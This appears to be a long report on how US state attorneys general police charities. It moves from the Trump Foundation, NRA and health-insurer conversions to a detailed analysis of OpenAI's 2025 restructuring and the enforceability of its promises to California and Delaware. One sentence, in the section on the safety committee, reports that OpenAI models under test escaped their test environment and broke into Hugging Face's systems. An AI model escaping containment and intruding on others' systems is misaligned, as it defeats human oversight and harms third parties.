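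It got most of this in about seventeen months. The foundation agreed in December 2018 to dissolve under a judge's supervision, according to Newsday. In November 2019 the court ordered Trump to pay $2 million over a 2016 fundraiser his campaign had run in the foundation's name. Trump also made nineteen admissions about misusing the foundation's funds, according to Axios' *Trump pays charities $2M to resolve foundation funds misuse lawsuit* (2019), and repaid $11,525 that the foundation had spent at a charity auction. The settlement set conditions for any future role he took in a New York charity, according to the court's *Decision on Motion* (2019). Trump called the violations "technical" and the case "politically motivated harassment", according to The NonProfit Times' *Trump Ordered To Pay $2 Million*. The foundation's remaining money, about $1.78 million, went to other charities.

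The National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights group, fought much harder. New York Attorney General Letitia James had authority over it because it is a nonprofit chartered in the state, even though its headquarters are in Virginia. In August 2020 James sued the NRA, its longtime leader Wayne LaPierre and three other current or former executives. She alleged that they had spent its money on private flights, luxury travel and contracts for friends, and asked the court to dissolve the NRA, make the executives repay the money and bar them from running New York charities. The NRA called the case political. James had described the group as a "terrorist organization" while campaigning in 2018.

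The NRA filed for bankruptcy in January 2021 and planned to move its charter to Texas. A federal judge dismissed the bankruptcy that May, finding that the NRA had filed it to gain an advantage over New York State. But in March 2022 Justice Joel Cohen of the New York Supreme Court, a trial court, refused to let James seek the NRA's dissolution. He reasoned that the alleged misconduct had mainly hurt the NRA and its members, and that the court could deal with it without closing an organisation through which millions of people expressed their views.

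The claims about money did go to trial. In February 2024 a jury ordered LaPierre, who had resigned just before the trial, to repay the NRA about $4.35 million, and its former finance chief to repay $2 million. That July, Cohen barred LaPierre from paid work for the NRA for ten years but refused to appoint an outside monitor. After four years the state had recovered money and kept LaPierre out, but James could not force the NRA to close, which had been the state's most drastic request. The Trump Foundation had closed because the people who ran it agreed to close it.

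### What happened when health charities became companies

In the 1980s and 1990s many nonprofit hospitals and health insurers became for-profit companies or sold themselves to one. These conversions are the closest precedent for OpenAI. In each case a charity had built a business that investors wanted to own, and somebody had to decide what the charity should receive in return. Usually they decided that the charity's full value should go to a new foundation with a similar purpose.

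Getting a fair price was difficult because a charity's managers might expect jobs at the new company, which gave them little reason to bargain hard against it.

Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, is the best-known example. In 1993 it moved most of its business into a new for-profit company, WellPoint Health Networks, sold about a fifth of the shares to the public, and kept the rest. It argued that because it was still a nonprofit, it had not converted and did not owe the public a new charitable endowment. Consumer groups and legislators objected. California's Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans at the time, eventually insisted that the full value of Blue Cross's WellPoint shares go to charitable purposes.

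In 1996, Blue Cross endowed two foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, with about $3 billion in cash and WellPoint stock. The stock market had largely set that price. WellPoint's shares had traded publicly since the 1993 share sale, so anyone could calculate the market value of the charity's stake. Taking part of the payment in stock also meant that the foundations would benefit if the market had undervalued the company. The regulator had leverage because WellPoint needed its approval to complete the restructuring.

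The attorney general did not lead this case, which is a reason not to count it as a simple success for charity enforcement. But the case influenced what attorneys general later asked for. In 1998 their national association published a model law for health care conversions, and by 2004 almost half the states had legislation on the subject, according to Brody. Under a typical statute, the hospital must disclose the terms, the public gets a hearing, and the attorney general can reject the deal. The parties usually pay for the state's appraisers.

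The comparison with OpenAI has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange when it recapitalized, so the charity's stake had no public market price. Second, a health charity could replace much of its work with money, since a foundation with $3 billion can pay for clinics. If the mission of OpenAI's charity depends on controlling the company, a fair price for the business isn't enough, because even $130 billion might not buy influence over how that company builds AGI.

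Courts have disagreed about whether a hospital's board may change its mission. In 1999 the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital asked a New York judge to approve the sale of its property, because state law required a court's approval and notice to the attorney general. The attorney general objected, and the judge refused, holding that turning away from a charity's "central and well-understood mission" should be a last resort. Massachusetts lost a similar argument in *Attorney General v. Hahnemann Hospital* (1986). Its lawyers argued that people who give to a home for abandoned animals don't expect a later board to take up vivisection, but the court let the board amend the hospital's purposes so that it could sell its assets.

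### How many people do this work?

The best count of charity regulators is in *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016), a study by Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute. The researchers reviewed the laws of 56 jurisdictions, including the District of Columbia and the territories, and in 2013 and 2014 surveyed the offices that oversee charities there. They also interviewed officials at 39 offices, promising confidentiality so they would speak frankly.

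The 48 jurisdictions that answered the staffing question had about 355 people overseeing charities, including accountants and support staff. Fifteen of them (31%) had less than one full-time post, and more than half had fewer than three. Among attorney general offices alone, 39% had less than one full-time post for this work. About half of the offices said their staff numbers had not changed since 2008. Lott and colleagues remark that many had so few people that the numbers "could not have gotten much lower".

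The United States has about 1.4 million charities (Gano and Emerson, 2025, *Toward the Ideal of Uniformity, Transparency and Efficiency in State Regulation*), so 355 people would mean roughly one person for every 4,000 charities. The number of investigators is lower still. Gano and Emerson, both retired state charity officials, write that most of the states' resources go to processing registrations. Cases usually start with a complaint, a notice from the charity or a news story, rather than with an official spotting something odd in the filings.

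There seems to have been no national headcount since the 2013–14 survey, so it is risky to assume that offices are as small today. Gano and Emerson still gave much the same proportions in 2025, with most states having fewer than three full-time posts and a third having less than one. They put the share of states with ten or more at 9%, but the 2016 study's figure was nine jurisdictions, or 19%, so the 9% may be a mistake.

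The states that matter most for AI labs have had more charity lawyers than is typical. California had ten in 2002 and New York had eighteen, according to figures Brody cites from a Michigan audit. But each of California's lawyers still had about 8,200 registered charities to oversee. New York's attorney general complained that same year that the office had six accountants for 40,000 charities and tracked the charities on index cards.

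Small offices can bring large cases by borrowing lawyers from elsewhere in the attorney general's department, and most do. So headcount is probably a better guide to whether a state will notice a problem than to whether it can win a lawsuit. Many charities also don't have to tell the attorney general about their most important decisions. Only about a third of the attorneys general in the 2016 study had a right to be told when a charity sold its assets, and only 14% when it amended its articles of incorporation, which state its purpose.

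More staff would not have fixed every failure. When the Foundation for New Era Philanthropy, a Pennsylvania charity, collapsed in 1995, state officials had known about its suspicious fundraising scheme for about 23 months. Investigators for the state legislature concluded that staffing was not the problem. The regulators had been too deferential to the founder, who had wealthy and respectable friends.

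### Do elections help or hurt?

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, including California and Delaware, and many attorneys general want higher office. Brody argues that elections and ambition lead them to avoid investigating charities with powerful friends and to step into popular fights over decisions that the law leaves to a charity's board. In particular, they try to keep a charity's money and jobs in their own state, even if its founders never asked for that.

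Hershey is Brody's main example. She writes that Fisher "practically treated the Hershey assets as his election campaign funds", and his campaign did run an advertisement about the jobs he had saved. In Illinois, the attorney general joined a lawsuit to stop the Terra Foundation for the Arts from moving its museum of American art from Chicago to Washington, although the foundation's articles had no geographical restriction. Under the 2001 settlement, the art had to stay in Illinois for fifty years, and most directors had to live in the state for at least twenty-five. Two years later, the new board announced it would close the museum anyway and lend its most important paintings to the Art Institute of Chicago. Brody had advised the directors on the losing side, so her account of this case is not neutral.

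Attorneys general may also fight one another. In 2002 a hospital chain offered $1.125 billion for Health Midwest, a nonprofit hospital system in Kansas and Missouri. Each state's attorney general sued to remove Health Midwest's board. They settled in 2003 by creating a foundation for each state, with about $520 million left for the two foundations after expenses. A similar dispute could arise over a company based in one state and chartered in another.

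Elections also give voters a way to remove an attorney general who ignores a scandal. Almost nobody else can hold the office to account, since private plaintiffs rarely have standing to challenge lax enforcement. Appointing attorneys general does not remove politics. Bronster was an appointee, and she lost office while pursuing trustees with powerful connections. Underwood, who sued the Trump Foundation, was filling a vacancy and did not run for election, but Trump still called the case political.

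The accountability argument is strongest when the voters and the beneficiaries are mostly the same people. Many Hawaiians cared about the Kamehameha Schools, so public anger pushed the state to protect the trust. In Pennsylvania, elections made Fisher answerable to the workers of Hershey but not to the school's future pupils, who could not vote. Brody's worry therefore seems stronger for OpenAI, whose beneficiaries are worldwide, than for most of the charities she studied.

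### Cases that leave no trace

Famous cases are a poor sample of what attorneys general do. Charities usually prefer to settle quietly, because public accusations can scare off donors. The state also has a reason to be discreet, since it is supposed to protect the charity's assets as well as enforce the law, and bad publicity can reduce those assets. In the 2016 study, 98% of offices reported dealing with problems by correspondence and 85% by informal resolution. Lott and colleagues did not collect data on how often any office brought a case.

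Some enforcement that doesn't appear in court judgments is probably very effective. New York officials searched charities' federal tax returns for loans to directors and officers, which are illegal in that state. They sent letters demanding that the charities correct the problem, and almost all complied without a lawsuit, according to Gano and Emerson.

It would also miss investigations that nobody opened. NASCO's *Annual Report on State Enforcement and Regulation* (2024), from the National Association of State Charity Officials, collects enforcement cases state by state, but a list of cases omits complaints that an office rejected or never received. Outsiders also can't tell whether a regulator that took no action found nothing wrong, lacked the staff to look or was afraid of what it would find. The known cases therefore can't be used to calculate a success rate. They are more useful for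 working out what helps a state win once it has decided to act.

### When states have won

States have done best when a charity's leaders enriched themselves. Spending on things like private flights leaves records, and a judge can order repayment without deciding how a school or a gun-rights group should be run. An AI lab's directors would face the same risk if they secretly profited from a deal. Past cases give much less reason to expect a state to win if the directors had honestly decided that releasing a model quickly was best for humanity.

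States have done better in disputes over mission when the charity needed approval from a court or regulator. The Manhattan hospital had to persuade a judge that its sale was justified, and WellPoint could not finish its restructuring without the regulator's approval. But in Massachusetts, the attorney general had to show that the board had no power to do what it planned, and lost. A state without a formal veto can sometimes get a similar effect by threatening to sue before a deal closes, since investors dislike uncertainty. Hershey's trustees, for example, gave up within weeks, before any court had finally decided whether Fisher was right.

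Hawaii's attorney general also had important help from an essay that turned public opinion, two trustees willing to sue a colleague, and a federal agency that threatened the estate's tax exemption. A determined, united board with a good legal budget would have been harder to challenge.

States mostly obtained repayments, resignations and new rules for the board. Someone has to keep checking on such changes. Pennsylvania, for example, had to revisit the pay of Hershey trustees. An attorney general has the most leverage while a charity needs something from the state, so it helps to get precise promises before the deal closes and to keep the right to enforce them afterwards.

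## How did two attorneys general come to change OpenAI's restructuring?

For about a year, OpenAI needed Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, and Rob Bonta, California's, not to oppose its restructuring. No statute clearly required their consent, but either could have sued to block it. In October 2025, both declined to object. By then, OpenAI had dropped its plan to free the business from the charity's control, but it had also removed the cap on investors' profits.

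### The plan of December 2024

In September 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI would move control of its core business from the nonprofit to a public benefit corporation. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had been telling California Attorney General Rob Bonta since January that OpenAI no longer behaved like a charity. Its *Fourth Letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta* argued that if OpenAI converted, it would have to give up its charitable assets.

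Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024, in response to the news. California's start date is less clear. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year-and-a-half investigation, which would have begun around April 2024, months before the first reports of the plan.

On 6 December one of Bonta's deputies wrote to OpenAI to ask for details of its restructuring, its plan for transferring assets out of the nonprofit, and the value of those assets, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*. Six days later Meta, a competitor, urged Bonta to stop the conversion, arguing that other startups would copy OpenAI by using a charity's tax privileges until they were ready to make money.

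OpenAI published its plan on 27 December. The public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would get shares in it and hire staff for charitable projects. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* quotes OpenAI as saying it had to become "an enduring company". Under the plan, the attorneys general would have lost nearly all their authority over how OpenAI develops AI.

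### What gave the states leverage

OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to receive the full $40 billion from a funding round led by SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, according to Fortune. OpenAI told Bonta that many potential investors had turned it down because of its structure, and that the money it did raise was "conditioned on near-term structure changes". It meant this as a reason to allow the restructuring, but it also showed him how expensive a delay would be. A lawsuit could easily have lasted beyond December, so either state could have seriously harmed OpenAI by suing, even without winning.

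The states also had reason to be careful with this threat, because most of the charity's wealth was its stake in the business that needed the money. OpenAI argued that if it fell behind, competitors with no charitable mission would control AGI instead. One of them, Google, planned to spend $75 billion on AI that year. So the states had more to gain from changing the deal than from blocking it.

Jennings's office hired independent lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyse the transaction. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the office aimed to put the safety mission ahead of profit, keep the nonprofit in control, and get the nonprofit fair treatment financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology.

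### The petitions of April 2025

Two coalitions with different aims wrote to the states that month. On 9 April, more than fifty California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups petitioned Bonta to investigate OpenAI and sue it. The petition was a formal step that would require Bonta to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025).

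The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accepted that moving staff, research and computing resources into the for-profit arm in 2019 had been technically lawful, but only because the charity's board clearly controlled that arm. It argued that November 2023 showed this control wasn't real, because people with a financial interest in OpenAI had overturned the board's decision to remove Altman. The December plan would end even the formal control. The new company's directors would be allowed to pursue the public good, whereas the charity's directors were required to.

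The petitioners wanted Bonta to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the charity's assets, and transfer them to independent nonprofits. California regulators had obtained something similar from health charities in the 1990s.

Not For Private Gain, the campaign by former OpenAI employees and legal experts, cared more about control than money. In a letter of 17 April to both attorneys general, the campaign argued that no sum of money would serve the charity's purpose better than control of a leading AI company (Not For Private Gain, 2025). This argument assumes that the charity's directors would use their control, and the other coalition had good reason to doubt that they would.

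OpenAI was still defending its December plan. In response to the former employees, it said the nonprofit would grow as the for-profit grew, according to MarketBeat. But on 5 May it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

### What did "control" mean?

OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition ten days later. They wrote that the petitioners wanted Bonta to stop a restructuring "that is not being contemplated", and that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. This was correct by then, but the petition had accurately described OpenAI's published plan when the coalition filed it.

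The lawyers' other arguments did not depend on the change of plan. They said the charity's main assets were its interests in the for-profit arm, and that nobody had diverted those interests to private use. They argued that investors and employees could profit from a charity's business as long as the charity controlled it, and cited the foundation that owns the company behind the Firefox browser. They also called it "outrageous" to claim that employees had backed Altman for the money.

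Under the new plan, the nonprofit would appoint the corporation's directors and could remove them at any time, and any sale of the company or change to its mission would need the nonprofit's approval. In a May letter, Not For Private Gain (2025) explained why such powers might not be enough. A shareholder who elects directors doesn't run the company, and even directors chosen by the nonprofit would have to balance the mission against stockholders' returns. If they favoured profit, the nonprofit could replace them, but the new directors would have the same duty and might make the same decision. The old for-profit arm had avoided this problem because its operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit, and the nonprofit managed it directly.

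The campaigners therefore asked the states to make the mission the directors' primary duty in the new company's charter. They also wanted the nonprofit to have at least its old powers, including the power to fire executives, or an equally strong and independent means of enforcement. They got part of this in October. The charter puts the mission first in safety and security decisions but not in others, such as what the company lobbies for. The nonprofit can remove directors, but it no longer manages the business.

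### The warning about young users

The talks continued through the summer. In August, the parents of a California teenager sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their son on how to kill himself, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. On 5 September, Jennings and Bonta told OpenAI in a letter that they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teenagers. The letter followed a meeting with OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington, Delaware, that week, according to the Associated Press's *Attorney generals warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025).

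The two attorneys general told OpenAI that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this. They also wrote that they had to "accelerate and amplify safety" during the restructuring talks. The radio station WJBC reported that OpenAI had already announced changes to how its chatbots respond to people in crisis and stronger protections for teenagers. Board chair Bret Taylor said OpenAI was "fully committed" to addressing the officials' concerns.

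The two attorneys general could claim that OpenAI was betraying its charitable purpose while the company was waiting to hear whether they would sue. An attorney general worried about another company's chatbot can use consumer protection law but usually can't make that claim.

### What was the nonprofit's stake worth?

The 2019 structure capped the first investors' profits at a hundred times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. Microsoft later invested $10 billion on different terms. According to press reports cited in the petition, Microsoft would receive up to 75% of profits until it had its money back. It would then receive 49%, and the nonprofit 2%, until Microsoft reached a cap of $92 billion.

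So the nonprofit's interest would bring in little unless OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, in which case it could be worth more than everyone else's combined. OpenAI capped investors' returns for that reason. Altman said in 2020 that a company that built AGI might capture nearly all future wealth, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

In the recapitalization the nonprofit exchanged this interest for ordinary shares and the warrant. The size of its proposed stake grew during the review:

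| Date | Nonprofit's financial interest | Share of OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 (reported) | Small stake, plus all profits above the caps | About 2% |
| January 2025 (reported) | $30 billion in shares | 9–19%, depending on the valuation |
| September 2025 (announced) | $100 billion in shares | About 20% |
| October 2025 (final) | $130 billion in shares, plus the warrant | 26% |

The increase from 2% to 26% leaves out the profits above the caps, which would have gone to the nonprofit under the old terms. Suppose, for illustration, that all the caps add up to $1 trillion, and ignore the warrant, later share sales and the timing of payments. If OpenAI pays out $500 billion, the nonprofit gets $10 billion under the old terms and $130 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI pays out $10 trillion, the nonprofit gets about $9 trillion under the old terms and $2.6 trillion under the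 new ones. If these were the only two possible outcomes, the nonprofit would gain on average from the exchange as long as the chance of the larger payout was below about 2%. Someone who took OpenAI's statements about AGI seriously would probably put that chance higher.

Outsiders couldn't do this calculation with real numbers. When the deal closed, OpenAI had not disclosed the details of the caps or how many shares the warrant would provide, according to Not For Private Gain.

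Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, written the day after the September announcement, proposed a different test. Investors' estimates of OpenAI's value had risen from $86 billion to about $500 billion in less than two years, and Public Citizen thought this was largely because investors expected the cap to be removed. It argued that the nonprofit should receive at least the difference between $500 billion and what OpenAI would be worth with the cap. This is a sensible way to measure what investors gained, but nobody can observe OpenAI's value with the cap, and much of the rise may have come from ChatGPT's success.

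The petitioners' figure was less useful. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* cited up to $300 billion in charitable assets, which was OpenAI's entire reported valuation and left nothing for the investors who had paid for most of the company's growth.

Whether the nonprofit kept control also affected the price of its interest in OpenAI. Buyers usually pay extra for control of a company, and in October 2024 Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, estimated that control of OpenAI was worth at least $30 billion. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's interest. OpenAI called the bid a sham and said it was irrelevant anyway, because the nonprofit wasn't giving up control. That reasoning holds unless the control exists only on paper, in which case the nonprofit has effectively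 given it up without being paid for it.

### How did the states decide that the price was fair?

Delaware's announcement names Moelis but doesn't give its valuation or explain how Moelis compared the shares with the profits above the caps. California's memorandum with OpenAI (California Attorney General, 2025) says that Bonta will not object "in reliance on" what OpenAI has told the state, including that the deal is "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. It adds that the state is relying "solely" on OpenAI's information and statements.

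This wording protects California if OpenAI left out something important, since the state also reserved all its rights. But it means the memorandum contains no independent finding that the price was fair. The memorandum mentions the attorney general's advisers, so Bonta's office may well have done its own analysis. The public can't check either state's work, though, and a charity's $130 billion stake seems important enough to justify publishing at least a summary.

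### Did the states settle too cheaply?

Critics mostly compare the result with the 2019 structure. By that standard, the nonprofit lost direct management of the business, all profits above the caps, and the right to govern AGI once OpenAI built it. Weissman called its remaining control "illusory" and said there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The board did try to do so in November 2023, but its failure arguably supports Weissman's point. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters that having the same people on both boards created "a bazillion conflicts of interest".

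Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, called the agreement "a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). That description is hard to accept because the agreement followed a review of more than a year.

In its announcement, Delaware compared the result with OpenAI's first proposal, which would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Attorney General Jennings described "a long and intensive negotiation" that put safety and security first while letting OpenAI remain "a global innovator". Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told CalMatters that the nonprofit's safety committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal, but that much would depend on its members. Not For Private Gain considered the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's mission but called the outcome a substantial improvement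 on the December plan.

The officials also had to consider whether they could win a lawsuit and what winning would achieve. They would probably have had to show that OpenAI's directors had no right to choose this structure, and in 1986 Massachusetts had lost a similar argument about a hospital. A complete victory would have kept the 2019 structure in place, with possibly much less money and much the same directors, who would have been no more willing to overrule Altman.

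This makes the decision to bargain over control look reasonable. The states' case on price is much weaker, because neither state showed publicly that a 26% stake and a warrant were a fair exchange for the profits above the caps.

California also bargained for OpenAI's promise to stay in the state, which Bonta's statement lists among the concessions. The memorandum's opening paragraphs mention thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year for California's economy. This fits Evelyn Brody's warning that elected attorneys general try to keep a charity's money and jobs at home. The promise does more for California's voters than for the rest of humanity, which OpenAI's mission is also meant to serve, but there is no sign that Bonta accepted weaker safety terms in return.

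### How much did the states change?

Delaware and OpenAI both credit the attorneys general with some part in the May reversal. Delaware says it followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, and OpenAI says in its letter that its board decided after talks with both offices and with civic leaders. Each had a reason to say so, since Jennings wanted credit for the result and OpenAI still wanted the states' goodwill.

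OpenAI's managers had their own reasons to keep the nonprofit in control. In February 2025, after Musk's bid, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover. Musk's lawsuit also put pressure on OpenAI. In March a federal judge refused to block the restructuring but offered an early trial. OpenAI might therefore have given the nonprofit some kind of voting control even if the attorneys general had done nothing.

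The states probably deserve more credit for the safety terms. In its letter of 15 May, OpenAI already offered the nonprofit the power to appoint and remove directors, but those directors would still balance the mission against other interests, with no exception for safety. That exception appears in the October terms, after Jennings and Bonta had pressed OpenAI about safety over the summer. The safety committee's powers date from a board resolution of September 2024, so the states mostly preserved those.

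The attorneys general's effect on the nonprofit's finances is harder to measure. If the $30 billion reported in January 2025 was based on OpenAI's October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, the nonprofit's share rose only from 19% to 26%, and most of the increase in dollars came from the company's growth. If it was based on the $340 billion valuation that OpenAI was then seeking, the share nearly tripled. Musk's offer may also have helped, because $30 billion was hard to defend after he had publicly bid more than three times as much.

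The states seem to have had the least influence on the profit cap. Investors had reportedly made their funding conditional on its removal, OpenAI confirmed in May that it would remove the cap, and neither state's October terms restored it.

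## What did OpenAI promise the states, and what can they enforce?

OpenAI's promises to the states are in two documents. OpenAI and Bonta's office signed the California memorandum, dated 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued the Delaware statement the next day. Most of the terms specify who decides and which interests they may consider, but leave the decisions to OpenAI's directors. For example, the Foundation must keep a committee that can halt a model's release, but nothing requires the committee to do so.

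### A contract without penalties

The California Attorney General's memorandum is a contract with 28 numbered clauses. Clauses 1 to 21 mostly describe what OpenAI will do. The state agrees in clause 22 not to object to the recapitalization, and the remaining clauses cover matters such as disputes and termination. A court would probably treat the commitments as binding promises, because the list opens with "It is therefore agreed" and most of the clauses use "will" or "shall". The commitments do, however, appear under the heading "Representations", which lawyers normally use for statements of fact.

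California's memorandum with OpenAI is a contract, which is harder to enforce than a court order. If the same terms were in a judgment, the state could ask a judge to punish a breach as contempt. Under the memorandum, it would have to file a new lawsuit in San Francisco's superior court, prove the breach and persuade the judge to order OpenAI to comply. The memorandum sets no penalties, and damages would be hard to calculate because it isn't clear how much money California would lose if, for example, OpenAI missed a meeting.

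The contract is between the attorney general and the Foundation. Many of the promises concern OpenAI Group, which is not a party in its own name. If OpenAI Group failed to publish a report, the state would probably have to argue that the Foundation had promised to make the company publish it. The Foundation would struggle to argue that it lacked that power, because it appoints OpenAI Group's directors.

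The memorandum has no end date, and both sides must agree in writing to end it. A later attorney general could release OpenAI from it without a public hearing or a judge's approval. Clause 25 excludes any understanding outside the document, so what OpenAI's executives said in a year of meetings binds the company only if it is in the text.

California kept all its other rights, including its ordinary powers over charities, which may be more useful than the contract. Not For Private Gain interprets the law as allowing the attorneys general to step in if the Foundation's directors failed to remove OpenAI Group directors who undermined the mission, or if they allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. In clause 6, OpenAI accepted that the Foundation "operates and holds charitable assets in California". That should make it harder for OpenAI to argue later that only Delaware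 may supervise the Foundation.

In the Delaware statement, Jennings decided not to object on condition that OpenAI accept a similar list of commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026) matched the two documents paragraph by paragraph. The Delaware statement lacks California's clauses on OpenAI's headquarters and on charitable assets in California, and OpenAI need not notify Delaware before moving a headquarters out of California. Otherwise the lists correspond closely, and the rule on safety decisions is worded almost identically.

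The Delaware statement adds few duties, but it gives a second state grounds to complain. Jennings can take a breach of the directors' duties to the Court of Chancery. After the deal, she said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

### Control through Class N stock

Clause 2 secures the Foundation's power to appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors. The other stockholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but this would be difficult at present. If the Foundation voted its 26% against removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to vote in favour.

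The Foundation's Class N stock is separate from its ordinary shares. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), who belong to the coalition that petitioned Bonta, point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell its whole financial stake and still choose the board. But selling would make it harder to protect the directors it had appointed, because holders of two-thirds of all the shares can remove them, and the Foundation would have no ordinary shares to vote against removal.

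Under clause 7, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval for several major steps. Clause 19 then requires the Foundation to notify California 21 days before consenting to some of them, but the two lists don't match:

| Step | Foundation's approval | 21 days' notice to California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change OpenAI Group's mission | Required | Required |
| Sell or merge the company so that control changes | Required | Required |
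| Sell material assets without a change of control | Required | Not required |
| Let other stock vote on appointing directors | Required | Required if it ends the Foundation's sole right by amending the charter |
| Remove the mission-only rule for safety decisions | Required | Not clearly required |
| Change the corporate governance guidelines | Required | Not required |
| Move a headquarters out of California | Not listed | Required |

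The approval rights bind OpenAI Group firmly, because a buyer's lawyers would check that the Foundation had approved a merger before the buyer paid. The Foundation's board decides whether to approve, and it must act for the mission. If the board approved a bad deal, no one would have broken clause 7, so the state would have to sue over the directors' duties instead.

Clause 3 makes OpenAI Group's mission identical to the Foundation's, which is defined in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation. Fortune (2026) reports that critics noticed OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring, but a shorter mission statement elsewhere doesn't amend the certificate. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI.

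The memorandum fixes the Foundation's mission only "as of the Recapitalization", and clause 19 does not list a later change to that mission among the changes that require notice. But if the Foundation changed its mission, OpenAI Group would have to change its own to keep the two identical, and OpenAI Group's change would require notice.

Clause 4 also requires OpenAI Group to publish the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, as its guide to carrying out the mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before it does. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions", but the clause as written requires only publication. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise to stop and assist would legally bind OpenAI Group only if it were in the company's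 certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

### Safety decisions on the mission alone

Clause 8 requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This rule replaces the balancing duty for these issues.

The rule is in OpenAI Group's certificate, so it would bind the directors even if California and OpenAI ended the memorandum. Removing the rule would require the Foundation's approval and would probably breach clause 8, though clause 19 doesn't clearly entitle the state to advance notice.

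Suppose a new model might help people carry out cyberattacks, and delaying it for three months would cost OpenAI $2 billion in revenue. Under the balancing duty, a director could treat the $2 billion as a reason to release it now. Clause 8 excludes the stockholders' loss, but the director could still argue that OpenAI needs the money for safety research, or that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead. OpenAI made the second argument to Bonta in May 2025 to defend its restructuring. Directors can therefore present commercial reasons as reasons about the mission, and sometimes those reasons will be good. Anyone reviewing the decision would need to see what the directors discussed at the time, which is why Not For Private Gain wants the attorneys general to require written records of such decisions.

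The rule's unclear scope is a bigger weakness. The rule covers "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", including everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee decide in that role. It clearly covers the decision to release a powerful model, but it is unclear whether it covers the share of computing power that goes to safety research or a contract with the Pentagon. Aguilar and Bracy note that OpenAI Group's certificate does not define "safety and security issues", and according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not publicly explained its interpretation by September 2026.

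So the directors are the first to decide what counts as a safety issue. If they treat a question as commercial, they can consider profit. A state could challenge that decision, but it would have to find out about it and then persuade a judge to adopt a definition that the attorneys general did not put in writing.

### The committee that can halt a release

Clause 9 requires OpenAI Group to sign a contract that gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The right must match the practice before the recapitalization, and the committee keeps the powers that the board gave it in a resolution of 15 September 2024. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the resolution. California is entitled to a copy of the contract and of any material amendment, so Bonta's office can check the terms.

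Clause 11 gives the committee its strongest power, which is to require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The committee can do so even when a model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

If OpenAI Group released a model over the committee's objection, the state would have about as clear a case as the memorandum allows. The company would have broken its contract with the Foundation, and the state could ask a judge to make the Foundation enforce it. The case would be much harder if the committee had approved a dangerous model, because approval would not break any clause. The state would have to show that the committee's members had breached their duties to the charity, for instance by ignoring evidence or putting OpenAI's profits first.

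The clause also leaves some doubt about how much power the committee has over models that OpenAI has not released. The committee oversees "development and deployment", and "mitigation measures" may well be broad enough to include stopping a training run, but the only drastic step the clause names is halting a release. This matters because models can do damage before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

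The committee has four members, according to *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against the original restructuring plan. Only the chair has to stay off OpenAI Group's board, so the other three could all have duties to the company and outvote the chair.

Kolter, the chair, may attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and must receive the information its directors regularly receive and anything else they receive about safety. This right is useful but covers only what reaches the board. If managers don't tell the board about a failed safety test, clause 10 doesn't require them to tell Kolter.

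The memorandum doesn't require the committee to have its own staff or review every model. Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, told CalMatters that the committee needed more independence to work effectively. The Foundation must give California advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but clause 11 sets no minimum notice period and doesn't give the state power to reject them.

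### Who counts as an independent director?

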